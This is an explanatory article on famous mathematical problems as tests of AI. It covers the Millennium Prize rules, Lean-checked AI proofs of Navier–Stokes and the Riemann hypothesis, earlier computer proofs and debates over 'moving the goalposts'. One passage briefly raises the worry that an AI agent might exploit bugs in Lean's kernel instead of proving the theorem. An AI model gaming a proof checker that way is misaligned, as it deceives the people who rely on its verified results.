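# Famous open problems as tests of AI: the Millennium Prize problems and the charge of moving goalposts

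## How a famous problem comes to count as solved

People have long proposed famous unsolved problems in mathematics as tests of artificial intelligence (AI). Nobody can look up the answer to such a problem, strong mathematicians have tried and failed to solve it, and a proof either works or does not. The reasoning is that a machine that found a proof would have done original intellectual work. In 2026 AI systems settled several such problems, including two of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI), a private foundation, named those seven in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. In September the company OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the prime numbers.

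People disagree about what these results show. Critics often accuse AI sceptics of moving the goalposts, which means naming a task they think no machine can do and then naming a harder one when a machine does it. To judge that charge, we need to know what counted as success in the first place. Mathematics now has two quite different ways to decide this. One is the CMI's slow procedure, which relies on the judgment of mathematicians, and the other is a computer check of the proof, which can be done in a day.

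### The seven problems

The CMI announced its list in Paris on 24 May 2000, a century after David Hilbert had presented twenty-three open problems in the same city. In outline, following the Clay Mathematics Institute's *The Millennium Prize Problems*, the seven are:

- The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which concerns elliptic curves (the curves of certain cubic equations in two variables). It links the number of points on such a curve, counted modulo prime numbers, to its supply of rational points.
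- The Hodge conjecture, about the solution set of a system of algebraic equations and how much of its shape further algebraic equations can capture.
- The Navier–Stokes problem: do the equations for the flow of water and air always have smooth solutions?
- P versus NP: if it is easy to check a solution to a problem, is it also easy to find one?
- The Poincaré conjecture: a finite three-dimensional shape without an edge, in which every loop can shrink to a point, is a sphere up to stretching.
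- The Riemann hypothesis: all the "non-obvious" zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the primes, have real part 1/2. This limits how far the primes stray from their average distribution.
- The Yang–Mills problem: do the quantum versions of certain equations of particle physics exist as rigorous mathematics, and do they have a "mass gap", a least energy above zero?

Grigoriy Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, so the two proofs of 2026 leave four problems open.

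The CMI's stated aims were to record some of the hardest problems of the time, to show the public that mathematics still has an open frontier, and to reward achievement "of historical magnitude". Arthur Jaffe, the institute's first president, picked the problems with Alain Connes, Andrew Wiles and Edward Witten, and described the process in *The Millennium Grand Challenge in Mathematics* (2006). An early plan called for an open competition with fifty problems. Wiles, who feared "mathematical politics", talked Jaffe out of it, and the four worked in private by telephone. As Jaffe recalled it, the Riemann hypothesis and the Poincaré conjecture were on everybody's first list. The group added P versus NP after outside experts told them it was the leading open question in both computer science and logic. Jaffe acknowledged that taste played a part and that another board would have chosen differently.

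The CMI settled on prizes of $1 million late in its planning. In April 2000 Jaffe read that a publisher was offering that sum for a proof of another old conjecture, and he worried that the news would overshadow the institute's more modest plan. He thought the risk to the endowment was small because the problems were so hard that few were likely to be solved in the foreseeable future. Neither he nor the CMI gave testing machines as a reason for the prizes, though other people later used the problems that way.

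### The prize rules

The current rules date from 26 September 2018. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, the institute does not accept direct submissions or answer requests to recognize a solution. It watches the field itself because it believes a plausible solution would be "effectively unmissable". The short version, *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, lists three conditions that must hold before the institute will consider a solution.

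One condition is publication in a "Qualifying Outlet". This is ordinarily a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, with a named editorial board and referees who are experts in the field. The Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI) keeps no list of acceptable journals and doesn't advise authors on where to submit. It can relax its requirements for an outlet if experts advise that a published solution is likely to be correct.

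At least two years must then pass, counted from publication rather than from the announcement. A proof published in early 2027 could not win the prize before early 2029. Jaffe explained that refereeing gives a first check by expert colleagues, and the wait lets the wider community find any errors the referees missed.

The remaining condition is general acceptance of the solution by the worldwide mathematical community. The CMI alone decides whether that has happened. It may consider articles and books by independent researchers about the solution, conferences devoted to it, and awards it has won.

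The CMI examines the work only after all this. If it thinks a solution merits detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two or more of them experts in the area. The CMI makes its decision after the committee reports. It doesn't have to explain that decision, and its deliberations normally stay secret for fifty years.

For P versus NP and Navier–Stokes, the CMI treats a resolution in either direction alike. For the other five problems, it evaluates a counterexample as it would a proof, and may award the full prize if the counterexample really resolves the problem. If the counterexample rules out only a special case and the problem remains open in a modified form, the person who found it may get a small award from other funds. The terms seem to have been narrower at first. *Clay Mathematics Institute $1,000,000 Prize problems* (Shipman 2000), a mailing-list message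 sent in the week after the announcement, reported that only a positive solution would earn the full prize, with an explicit exception for P versus NP. On that account, the institute had widened its terms for Navier–Stokes by 2018, eight years before an AI system produced a proof that solutions of the equations can break down.

Under a separate clause on credit, the CMI pays "special attention" to whether a solution depends crucially on insights that somebody else published earlier. It can name the earlier work in the citation or include its author in the award. If it cannot settle the attribution, it can decline to award anything.

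The 2018 rules don't address non-human authors or mention AI, computer programs or formal proofs. A prize can go to "one person" or to several solvers "or their heirs", which presupposes human beings but doesn't explicitly exclude anything else. Jaffe's first sketch of the prize, from June 1998, limited the award to individuals "as distinct from an organization, department or other group of persons", but that sentence is absent from the current rules. It is therefore unclear whether a company, or a person who directed an AI system, would be eligible. The CMI can decide both questions as it likes, because only it may interpret or change the rules. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI will not claim the prize for Navier–Stokes.

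### Perelman and the Poincaré conjecture

The CMI has completed the procedure once. In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked whether the three-dimensional sphere is the only finite three-dimensional shape in which every loop can shrink to a point. On the surface of a doughnut, for example, a loop around the hole cannot. Many mathematicians offered proofs over the following century, and each time somebody found a flaw. Stephen Smale proved the analogue for spheres of five or more dimensions in 1961, and Michael Freedman later proved it for four. Both won Fields Medals, among the highest honours in mathematics, but neither had answered Poincaré's question about three dimensions.

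Richard Hamilton introduced the method that worked, the Ricci flow, in 1982. This equation smooths out the curvature of a shape much as heat spreads through a metal bar. Over time, the flow should make a lumpy shape regular enough to identify. Work on the conjecture stalled because parts of the shape could pinch off into singularities, where the equation breaks down. In preprints posted online in 2002 and 2003, Perelman showed that only a few kinds of singularity can occur. He also showed how to cut them out and restart the flow, and proved that they cannot crowd ever closer together in time until the method fails.

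He had posted only a sketch. Dozens of mathematicians spent several years filling in and checking the details, as Science News' *Million-dollar math prize awarded, but not necessarily accepted* recounts, and presented the full argument in several book-length manuscripts. Jaffe, writing while this work was under way, had foreseen that the prize would face difficulty if an author didn't write a solution down completely, or published it himself rather than in a journal. He left such cases to the institute's future advisers.

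On 18 March 2010, more than seven years after the first preprint, the Clay Mathematics Institute (2010) awarded Perelman the prize. A special committee of five (Simon Donaldson, David Gabai, Mikhail Gromov, Terence Tao and Andrew Wiles) recommended the award, the scientific advisory board agreed, and the directors made the final decision. Perelman turned the money down. He considered the award unfair because he thought his contribution was no greater than Hamilton's, according to The Independent's *Russian mathematician rejects $1m prize*. The institute's announcement had praised Hamilton at length as the driving force behind the theory of Ricci flow, but the award went to Perelman alone. By 2010 mathematicians agreed that the proof was right, and the open disagreement was over who deserved credit for it.

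### What a Lean proof establishes

A computer can do the checking if the proof is formal, meaning that it is written in a language that lets the computer verify every step. Mathematicians use Lean more than any other such language. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says he chose Lean mainly for its library, Mathlib, a large shared stock of definitions and theorems that new proofs can build on.

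Lean separates the statement of a theorem from its proof. The statement is code that defines a proposition, and the proof is further code that a small program called the kernel checks to see whether it proves that proposition. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guide for newcomers, gives the example of 2 + 2 = 5. A user can define and name this false statement but cannot supply a proof that the kernel accepts. A user can openly bypass the kernel in two ways, by marking a step as omitted with the word "sorry" or by adding an axiom, which is an assumption that Lean accepts without proof. Both appear in the output of a command that lists everything a proof assumes. For a complete proof, the list should contain nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

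How much passing Lean's check is worth depends on four conditions. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) set them out in mid-November, eight days before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared. The post is from the Xena Project, a blog about Lean run by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London.

The formal statement has to be faithful, which means it must mean the same thing as the problem mathematicians had in mind. The post has a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct at a glance: for all natural numbers a, b and c, and every n from 3 up, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the statement is false. An expert spots that in seconds, but longer statements are harder to check. When the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the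 largest theorems in mathematics, the definitions that give the statement its meaning ran to about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all with care. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that the system had managed to prove it. A statement is easiest to vouch for when it is already in Mathlib, as the Riemann hypothesis is, because Mathlib's maintainers have vetted it.

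The code also has to compile, so that other people can rebuild the whole proof on their own machines without errors. AI-written proofs can need more memory than an ordinary computer has. When Anthropic, another AI company, asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the result until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

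Next, the theorem that the code proves has to be identical to the statement that the experts approved. Lean's notation is so flexible that a user can redefine the natural numbers, or addition, and then prove something that only looks like a famous theorem. To guard against this, users can put the statement in a separate file that draws on Mathlib alone and have a program compare it with what the code proves. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools made this comparison for Alpöge's proof and found an exact match.

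Last, the proof has to be valid, so the kernel itself must not be faulty. This worry grew in 2026. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and that people found a run of them in Lean's kernel and other checkers that summer. Some wondered whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, had never seen an agent do this unless somebody had asked it to. The defence is to export the proof and run it through several checkers written by different people. Breitner built one, con-leche, and it has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged such checks on the day of the release. By that evening, con-leche and another independent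 checker had both accepted the full proof.

When all four conditions hold, the theorem is true, but a written paper published alongside the code may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a school-level theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a proof that factorized the expression wrongly. They asked it to translate that proof into Lean. The chatbot instead returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors, so the code compiled even though the original proof was wrong. They found milder mismatches between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code, but did not claim that the paper contains an error. Their point concerns what readers can learn from the paper and does not cast doubt on the theorem.

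### When the statement is wrong

Most bad claims of a proof go wrong in the statement being proved. In June 2026, *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP* (Arthanari, 2026) announced that a certain way of encoding the travelling salesman problem makes it solvable in polynomial time. That would settle P versus NP by showing that P = NP, which most experts think is false. The project's 36 Lean files compiled without errors, and according to Arthanari, the main chain of argument omitted no steps.

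In *AIX Global Innovations Claims to Have Solved All Six Millennium Prize Problems*, the consultant Marin Ivezic (2026) reports that somebody opened a public query about one such proof on the project's GitHub page the day after its announcement. The query pointed out that the author had defined the proposition at the top of the project, which was supposed to say P = NP, as "True". In Lean, "True" is a proposition with a one-word proof, so the kernel had certified nothing about computation. A later version replaced it with an axiom that still had no formal link to the classes P and NP. Ivezic does not name the project, but the month and the claim suggest that it is Arthanari's. The list of assumptions should reveal the axiom in the later version, but it would not reveal the fault in the original, which a person could find only by reading the definition.

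Ivezic wrote mainly about AIX Global Innovations, a company that claimed in August 2026 to have solved all six remaining Millennium Prize problems. Four of its six final results assumed the hard mathematics as premises. Lean will certify a theorem of the form "If these assumptions hold, the Riemann hypothesis follows," and such premises do not appear in the list of axioms. The entry for the Hodge conjecture proved an arithmetic statement about two short lists of whole numbers.

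Honest experts also get statements wrong. The lean-dojo collection *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* aims only to state the seven problems, and a review in September 2026 found several faults. The encoding of P versus NP made every problem a member of NP. An earlier version of Navier–Stokes joined the official alternatives with "or", and the combined statement has a short proof that involves no fluid dynamics. The maintainers repaired these faults but could not repair the statements of the Hodge conjecture and Yang–Mills, which they now mark as incomplete. In their version of the Hodge conjecture, the geometric objects contained no points, so the statement was vacuously true. Their version of Yang–Mills was so loosely connected to the physics that a two-dimensional toy model would satisfy it. Mathlib lacks much of what a faithful version of either would need. Buzzard's post mentions a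 separate attempt to state the Hodge conjecture that takes more than 10,000 lines. Until mathematicians agree on a faithful statement of either problem, no Lean check can settle it.

### Four questions and a definition

The two procedures only partly overlap. A Lean check serves most of the purpose of the two-year wait, and for the Riemann hypothesis it took the community about a day. However, it does not assign credit or explain the proof to anyone. In its description of the Navier–Stokes problem, the CMI says a proof is worth asking for because it gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". The 2018 rules do not make understanding a separate condition, though it is hard to see how a proof that nobody understood could gather the articles and conferences that count towards general acceptance.

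Four questions therefore need separate answers whenever somebody announces that an AI system has solved a famous problem. Was the stated problem solved, rather than a related one (as with Smale's theorem) or a faulty formal version? Is the proof correct? How much of the work came from the AI system, how much from the people who guided it, and how much from earlier mathematicians such as Hamilton? And what does the result show about the system's ability? Lean can be used to check correctness almost completely, and it helps establish whether the stated problem was solved. It has no bearing on the other two questions, which now cause most of the disagreement.

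The charge of moving the goalposts concerns the question about ability, but people usually use the phrase too loosely for anyone to check the charge. A criterion stated in advance is a test of AI ability that a named person or body put on record before the result that might meet it. Moving the goalposts means dropping or raising such a criterion because a machine has met it. Evidence that somebody did this must include a dated statement of the old criterion, a result that satisfies it as worded, and a later statement in which the same person or body asks for more.

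Much of what is called moving the goalposts doesn't fit this description. If one critic was content with a medal at a competition and another wants a new theory, they disagree, but neither has changed their standard. The CMI's two-year wait was in the rules from the beginning, though it looks slow beside a one-day check. Someone who accepts that a proof is correct and then asks who deserves the credit may have changed the subject, but hasn't changed the criterion. The "AI effect", the tendency to stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it, is harder to attribute to any particular person, because it usually concerns a general mood and seldom a recorded test.

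Moving the goalposts is not always wrong. A criterion is a guess about what a task requires, and a machine may meet it in a way its author had not imagined. For instance, it may find the answer in an old paper when the test was meant to show whether it could invent one. The author then learns that the test measured less than it seemed to, and has good reason to change it. Readers can check the record to see whether someone moved the goalposts, but to judge whether the change was justified, they need to consider how the machine got its result.

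## Chess and computer proofs before language models

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote several of the first AI programs, were among the first to state criteria in advance. Simon presented them in a banquet speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. The printed version, Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), made four predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints them. Simon and Newell predicted that a digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition", and that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". They also predicted that critics would find real aesthetic value in music written by a computer, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or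 qualitative statements.

Simon and Newell had some reason to be confident. Their program, the Logic Theorist, had found proofs for 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic. Simon told his audience that checking proofs was easy to mechanize, and that this program did the "creative" part of finding them.

The chess prediction came true in May 1997, almost thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. The prediction about a theorem is harder to date because Simon and Newell did not define "discover" or "important". The four-colour theorem of 1976 was important, but people devised the proof and left the calculations to a computer. In 1996 a program found a proof of the Robbins conjecture, but that result had far fewer consequences. On any ordinary reading, the prediction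 had come true by 2026, almost sixty years late.

### The four-colour theorem

Four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof in 1976. They supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map, so four colours suffice for any map with fewer countries. Nineteenth-century mathematicians had shown that such a map must contain a country with at most five neighbours. If that country has four neighbours or fewer, one can remove it, colour the rest with four colours, adjust a few colours and put it back. This gives a four-colouring of a map that was supposed to need five colours, which is a contradiction. The method fails when the country has five neighbours.

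Appel and Haken replaced this one difficult case with nearly 2,000 larger patches of countries, called configurations. They proved that the list is unavoidable, meaning that a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one configuration from it. They also proved that every configuration is reducible, meaning that a map containing it can be coloured with four colours if all smaller maps can. Therefore there is no smallest counterexample, and so no counterexample.

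People could follow the first half of this argument on paper, with patience. For the second half, a program checked which colourings of the ring of countries around each configuration could be extended inwards, if necessary after some recolouring outside. A ring of 14 countries, the largest size Appel and Haken used, has 199,291 essentially different colourings. Nobody could work through that many by hand for one large configuration, let alone hundreds.

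Mathematicians were still arguing about the proof fifteen years later. In *In response*, Wos (1993) circulated a July 1991 New York Times article in which Fan Chung, the editor of the *Journal of Graph Theory*, said that "a lot of people just reject the proof outright". Daniel Kleitman of MIT explained that mathematicians read a paper partly to see how its proof works. According to the article, many mathematicians would not consider such a problem really solved until someone found a proof that one person could follow line by line without help.

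Chung needed a policy because computer-aided papers kept arriving. Her test case was a proof that 28 is the smallest number of people at a party that guarantees either eight who all know one another or three who are all strangers. One member of her board wanted an independent computing organization to verify the result first. Another suggested a special section for announcements, with a note that nobody had verified the proof. Several wanted to accept only important theorems and to require authors to submit their programs. Chung accepted the paper without asking for the program. She said she would count computer assistance as "a minus" and a classical problem as a plus.

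### Tymoczko and Thurston

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko had set out the main objection in 1979, in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*. He held that a traditional proof is convincing, can in principle be written out in a formal system, and is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read and check all of it. Nobody had surveyed the reducibility half of the four-colour proof. Mathematicians believed it because they trusted a machine and its program, and Tymoczko thought this resembled a physicist's trust in an experiment. He claimed that anyone who accepts the theorem has changed the idea of proof and let empirical evidence into mathematics, but he did not conclude that the theorem was unproved.

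Paul Teller replied in 1980 that only the means of checking had changed. On his view, people need to survey a proof to find out whether it is correct, but an argument too long to survey can still be a proof. The later history favours Teller. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem, and a small, well-tested program now does the checking that nobody could do by eye. Tymoczko could answer that this still means trusting a machine. Either way, Tymoczko was describing a standard that mathematicians had relaxed to admit a computer's work, which is the opposite of what people usually mean by moving the goalposts.

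In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston (1994) thought the controversy reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and had little to do with doubts about the theorem or its proof. He compared it to the experience of someone new to computers who prints out the first 10,000 primes and finds that the list isn't what they wanted. He argued that mathematicians succeed when their work helps people understand and think more clearly, which a count of theorems does not measure.

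Thurston's best evidence came from his own career. As a young man he quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and wrote them up in a style few outsiders could follow. Within a couple of years, people were advising one another to stay out of the field because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped entering it, though he was sure that plenty of good questions remained. When he moved on to three-dimensional shapes, he changed his approach and sent explanatory notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people.

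Thurston wrote his essay to defend himself against criticism from Frank Quinn and Arthur Jaffe, who later helped to choose the Millennium Prize problems. Their article had warned against speculative mathematics and used Thurston's work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget it was a defence. In their reply, *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised Thurston's account but thought he had steered the discussion away from honest labelling of results and the need for a proof in the written record.

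Thurston probably also understated the doubts about correctness. The New York Times article reported that many mathematicians disliked trusting a program that few of them could check. Still, his essay shows that mathematicians wanted understanding from a proof designed by two people long before readers of the Riemann proof wanted it in 2026. He was less far-sighted about formal proofs, which he called "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" for the present, though he expected interactive programs to help people write them before many years had passed.

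### The Robbins conjecture

For the Robbins conjecture, a program found the argument itself. The problem concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of "or" and "not". Write x + y for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x". In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that three laws are enough to generate the whole of Boolean algebra: the order of a sum doesn't matter, its grouping doesn't matter, and

n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x.

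Herbert Robbins soon conjectured that a simpler equation could replace the third law:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

Every Boolean algebra satisfies this equation. The open question was whether everything that satisfies the equation and the two laws about sums is a Boolean algebra. Robbins and Huntington could not prove that it is, and neither could the logician Alfred Tarski or his students.

William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory described the solution in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (1996). Around 1980, his colleague Larry Wos had suggested that Steve Winker look for extra conditions that would make the conjecture true. Winker found several, including the condition that the algebra contains elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C). He proved by hand that this condition suffices, using insight from computer searches. The remaining step was to show that every Robbins algebra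 contains such a pair.

McCune's program, EQP, looked for a proof by contradiction. He gave it Robbins's equation and the assumption that no such pair exists, and built the two laws about sums into its method of matching expressions. EQP then derived consequences until two of them conflicted. The search took about eight days and 30 megabytes of memory, and finished on 10 October 1996. Because EQP could not write out its proof in a form that could be checked independently, McCune used the result to guide an older program, Otter, to prove the same theorem. A very simple third program checked Otter's proof. The University of Chicago Magazine's *Top of his game* (1997) reports that McCune and several outside mathematicians also checked the proof by hand.

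Nobody guided EQP during those eight days, but Robbins had posed the question, Winker had supplied the intermediate target, and McCune had written the program and chosen its search settings. The proof therefore scores high on autonomy for the last step and much lower for the problem as a whole.

On 10 December, the New York Times wrote that the proof "would have been called creative if a human had thought of it", but said that the conjectures computers had proved before were easy. Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* states that many of those earlier proofs were quite difficult. It adds that the Robbins theorem has a few theoretical applications and no known practical ones. The newspaper had praised the new result partly by belittling the old ones, which is a mild case of the AI effect.

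Other people were less impressed. On the day of the story Burkhead (1996), in *breakthrough in AI*, told a mailing list that people had given the program its conjecture, and that proving a theorem in complex analysis, the field to which the Riemann hypothesis belongs, would be another matter. Six days later Dubuque (1996), in *brute-force vs. intuition*, reposted an essay he had written before the Robbins proof and remarked that nothing new needed to be said. In the essay he held that brute-force search would never produce deep mathematics, and that the four-colour proof had added "a single bit of information" to mathematical knowledge. Neither man moved the goalposts, since Burkhead had no earlier criterion on record that EQP had met and Dubuque did not change his.

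Wos thought mathematicians had become defensive. "People don't want to think any machine can do something they can't do," he told the magazine. Yet he had himself resisted calling the programs he helped build artificial intelligence. In his reply to the 1991 article, he wrote that programs like Otter do not take a person's approach and would never replace mathematicians. He expected them to be useful because they did not imitate people.

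### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler wrote that equal balls cannot be packed more densely than in the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. They reduced the problem from infinitely many balls to one ball and its near neighbours, and represented each possible counterexample as a network of points and lines. A computer listed every network that met certain conditions, and further calculations showed that none could come from a real arrangement of balls. The argument also needed about a thousand inequalities, which a computer proved by calculating guaranteed upper and lower bounds.

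The *Annals of Mathematics*, perhaps the most respected journal in the subject, assigned twelve referees, who gave up after years of work. Henry Cohn, who edited the journal that later published the formal proof, wrote in *Mathematicians deliver formal proof of Kepler Conjecture* (2017) that the proof seemed to work, but the referees lacked the time and energy to verify all of it. Everything they had checked in detail was essentially right. The *Annals* published a shortened version in 2005, and another journal published the full proof in 2006, although the referees still had not completely certified it.

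Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the editors of the *Annals* also issued a new policy, under which the computer part of a paper "may not be checked line-by-line". They would instead examine how the authors had guarded against errors. As with the four-colour theorem, mathematicians adjusted the standard in the computer's favour. In effect, a leading journal now asked for less assurance about a calculation than referees normally seek about a written argument.

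Hales was frustrated, and he wanted a way around the referees. In January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof. The work took an estimated twenty person-years and finished in 2014. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, give the exact statement they proved. Take any set of points in space, each at least 2 apart, as the centres of balls of radius 1. Then there is a constant c such that, for every r of at least 1, a sphere of radius r contains at most

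πr³/√18 + cr²

of the points. The second term allows for the sphere's boundary, and it matters less and less as r grows. Three groups have run the whole verification, including one calculation that takes about 5,000 hours of processor time.

The formal proof did not show that the 1998 proof was correct. The team had rebuilt the argument around a new way of dividing up space and corrected hundreds of small errors, and could not say that the original was free of mistakes. The formal proof also depended on a translation between two proof checkers. One team had verified the list of networks in Isabelle, while the rest of the proof was checked in HOL Light. The statement of the Isabelle result was translated by hand into HOL Light, which accepted it as an assumption. Hales calls this translation "the weakest link" of the project. The question of whether a formal statement is faithful arose here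 for a step inside the proof.

The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture gave mathematicians the certainty that twelve referees could not. It did not make the original proof any easier to understand, and it provides almost no evidence about machine creativity, since people had planned every stage.

### The AI effect and Deep Blue

The charge that sceptics keep changing their standards is about as old as the four-colour proof. Pamela McCorduck made it in *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI first published in 1979. She wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking" (quoted in Krašovec, 2025, *The AI effect today*).

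A shorter version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", is usually attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. In *CV*, Tesler says that this is a misquotation, and that around 1970 he said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The common version is a joke about which programs get called AI, while Tesler's is about people who define humanity partly by its unique intelligence and so have to exclude from intelligence anything that a machine or an animal can do. He adds that others later called this the AI effect.

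Neither McCorduck's passage nor Tesler's remark names a critic who changed position. Krašovec's claim that the denials always come afterwards is too strong. The philosopher John Searle had argued since 1980 that running a program could never amount to understanding, and he applied the same view to Deep Blue in 1996. Krašovec also denies that early symbolic programs were intelligent, because they only applied preset rules. By that standard EQP would presumably not count as intelligent either, even though Krašovec's article complains about such denials. Researchers have since tried to measure the effect in experiments.

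In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone. His answer, quoted in Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, was no. Programs might come to beat everyone, he wrote, but they would be "programs of general intelligence", just as temperamental as people, and might prefer to talk about poetry.

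In February 1996 Deep Blue won the first game of a match against Kasparov but lost the match. Kasparov wrote in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* that a pawn sacrifice in that first game gave him his first glimpse of artificial intelligence. Hofstadter drew the opposite lesson in a New York Times report, reprinted as The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*: "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He still ranked music and literature higher, because he thought they required a soul.

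The dates complicate the common charge that this was a plain case of moving the goalposts. Hofstadter dropped chess as a criterion fifteen months before a machine beat the champion in a match, because a decade of progress had shown him where computer chess was heading. He kept music as a criterion, and it was not a new one. The same list of questions in his 1979 book had already predicted that no program would write beautiful music until it had emotions as complex as ours.

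Hofstadter also had a good reason to stop treating victory at chess as a sign of general intelligence. He had expected that only a general intelligence could play at that level, and Deep Blue showed that he was wrong. The machine chose its moves by searching enormous numbers of positions. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, pointed out that it couldn't say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

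Simon had expected a program to win as people do, by picking out the few moves worth examining, and he admitted in the same report that he had not foreseen the role of brute force. He still called what Deep Blue did thinking, because the program also discarded useless lines of play. So two people who had both been wrong about how a machine would win reached opposite conclusions about what its success meant. The result could not settle their disagreement, because neither had said beforehand how much the method would count.

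Hofstadter held to his view for years. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he asks in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, complaining that the program reveals nothing about how people play. By 2023 he had changed his mind about how soon machines might become much smarter than people. In The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth*, he says a run of successes, from chess and Go to translation and poetry, had shaken his belief that this would not happen any time soon.

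## Gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad

After chess, many AI researchers turned to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where the machine has to write proofs. The IMO is an annual competition for school students that began in 1959. Each country sends up to six contestants, who work alone on six problems over two days, with four and a half hours for three problems each day. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. A contestant who finds the right answer without proving it gets at most one point. According to *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, about 8% of contestants win gold, the next 16% silver and the next 24% bronze.

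Evan Chen, who helped with the grading in both years, describes it in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025). The organizers fix a marking scheme for each problem before the exam. Graders called coordinators then go through each solution with the leader of the contestant's team and agree on a score.

The contest appealed to AI researchers because the problems are new each year and experts can usually agree on whether a proof is correct. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's entry in 2025, told Scientific American that readers would disagree far more about a poem than a proof.

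### The Grand Challenge and the bet

Researchers who used Lean proposed the *IMO Grand Challenge*, which was to build an AI that could win a gold medal in a formal version of the contest. To avoid arguments about scoring, the AI would receive each problem as a Lean statement and return a Lean proof, which Lean's kernel had to check within ten minutes. The rules also set time limits and required the developers to release the AI as open source before the first day of the contest. In 2020 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told Quanta Magazine that an entry that year would probably score zero.

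Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about the risks of advanced AI, made a public bet based on the IMO Grand Challenge after arguing in November 2021 about how suddenly AI would advance. Under the terms recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Yudkowsky would win if, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's IMO reached a gold-medal score within the challenge's time limits. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Yudkowsky set aside the challenge's open-source rule because an AI could be able to win gold without being open source.

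Yudkowsky and Christiano bet their reputations rather than money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit as a forecaster, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92%, only slightly more than Yudkowsky's 84%.

Christiano gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and he defined in advance which problem that would be. It was problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). In either case, it was problem 3.

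He also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, while a bronze or silver would not change it. But he thought the bet mainly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and provided little evidence about the nature of intelligence.

### Silver, gold and a perfect score

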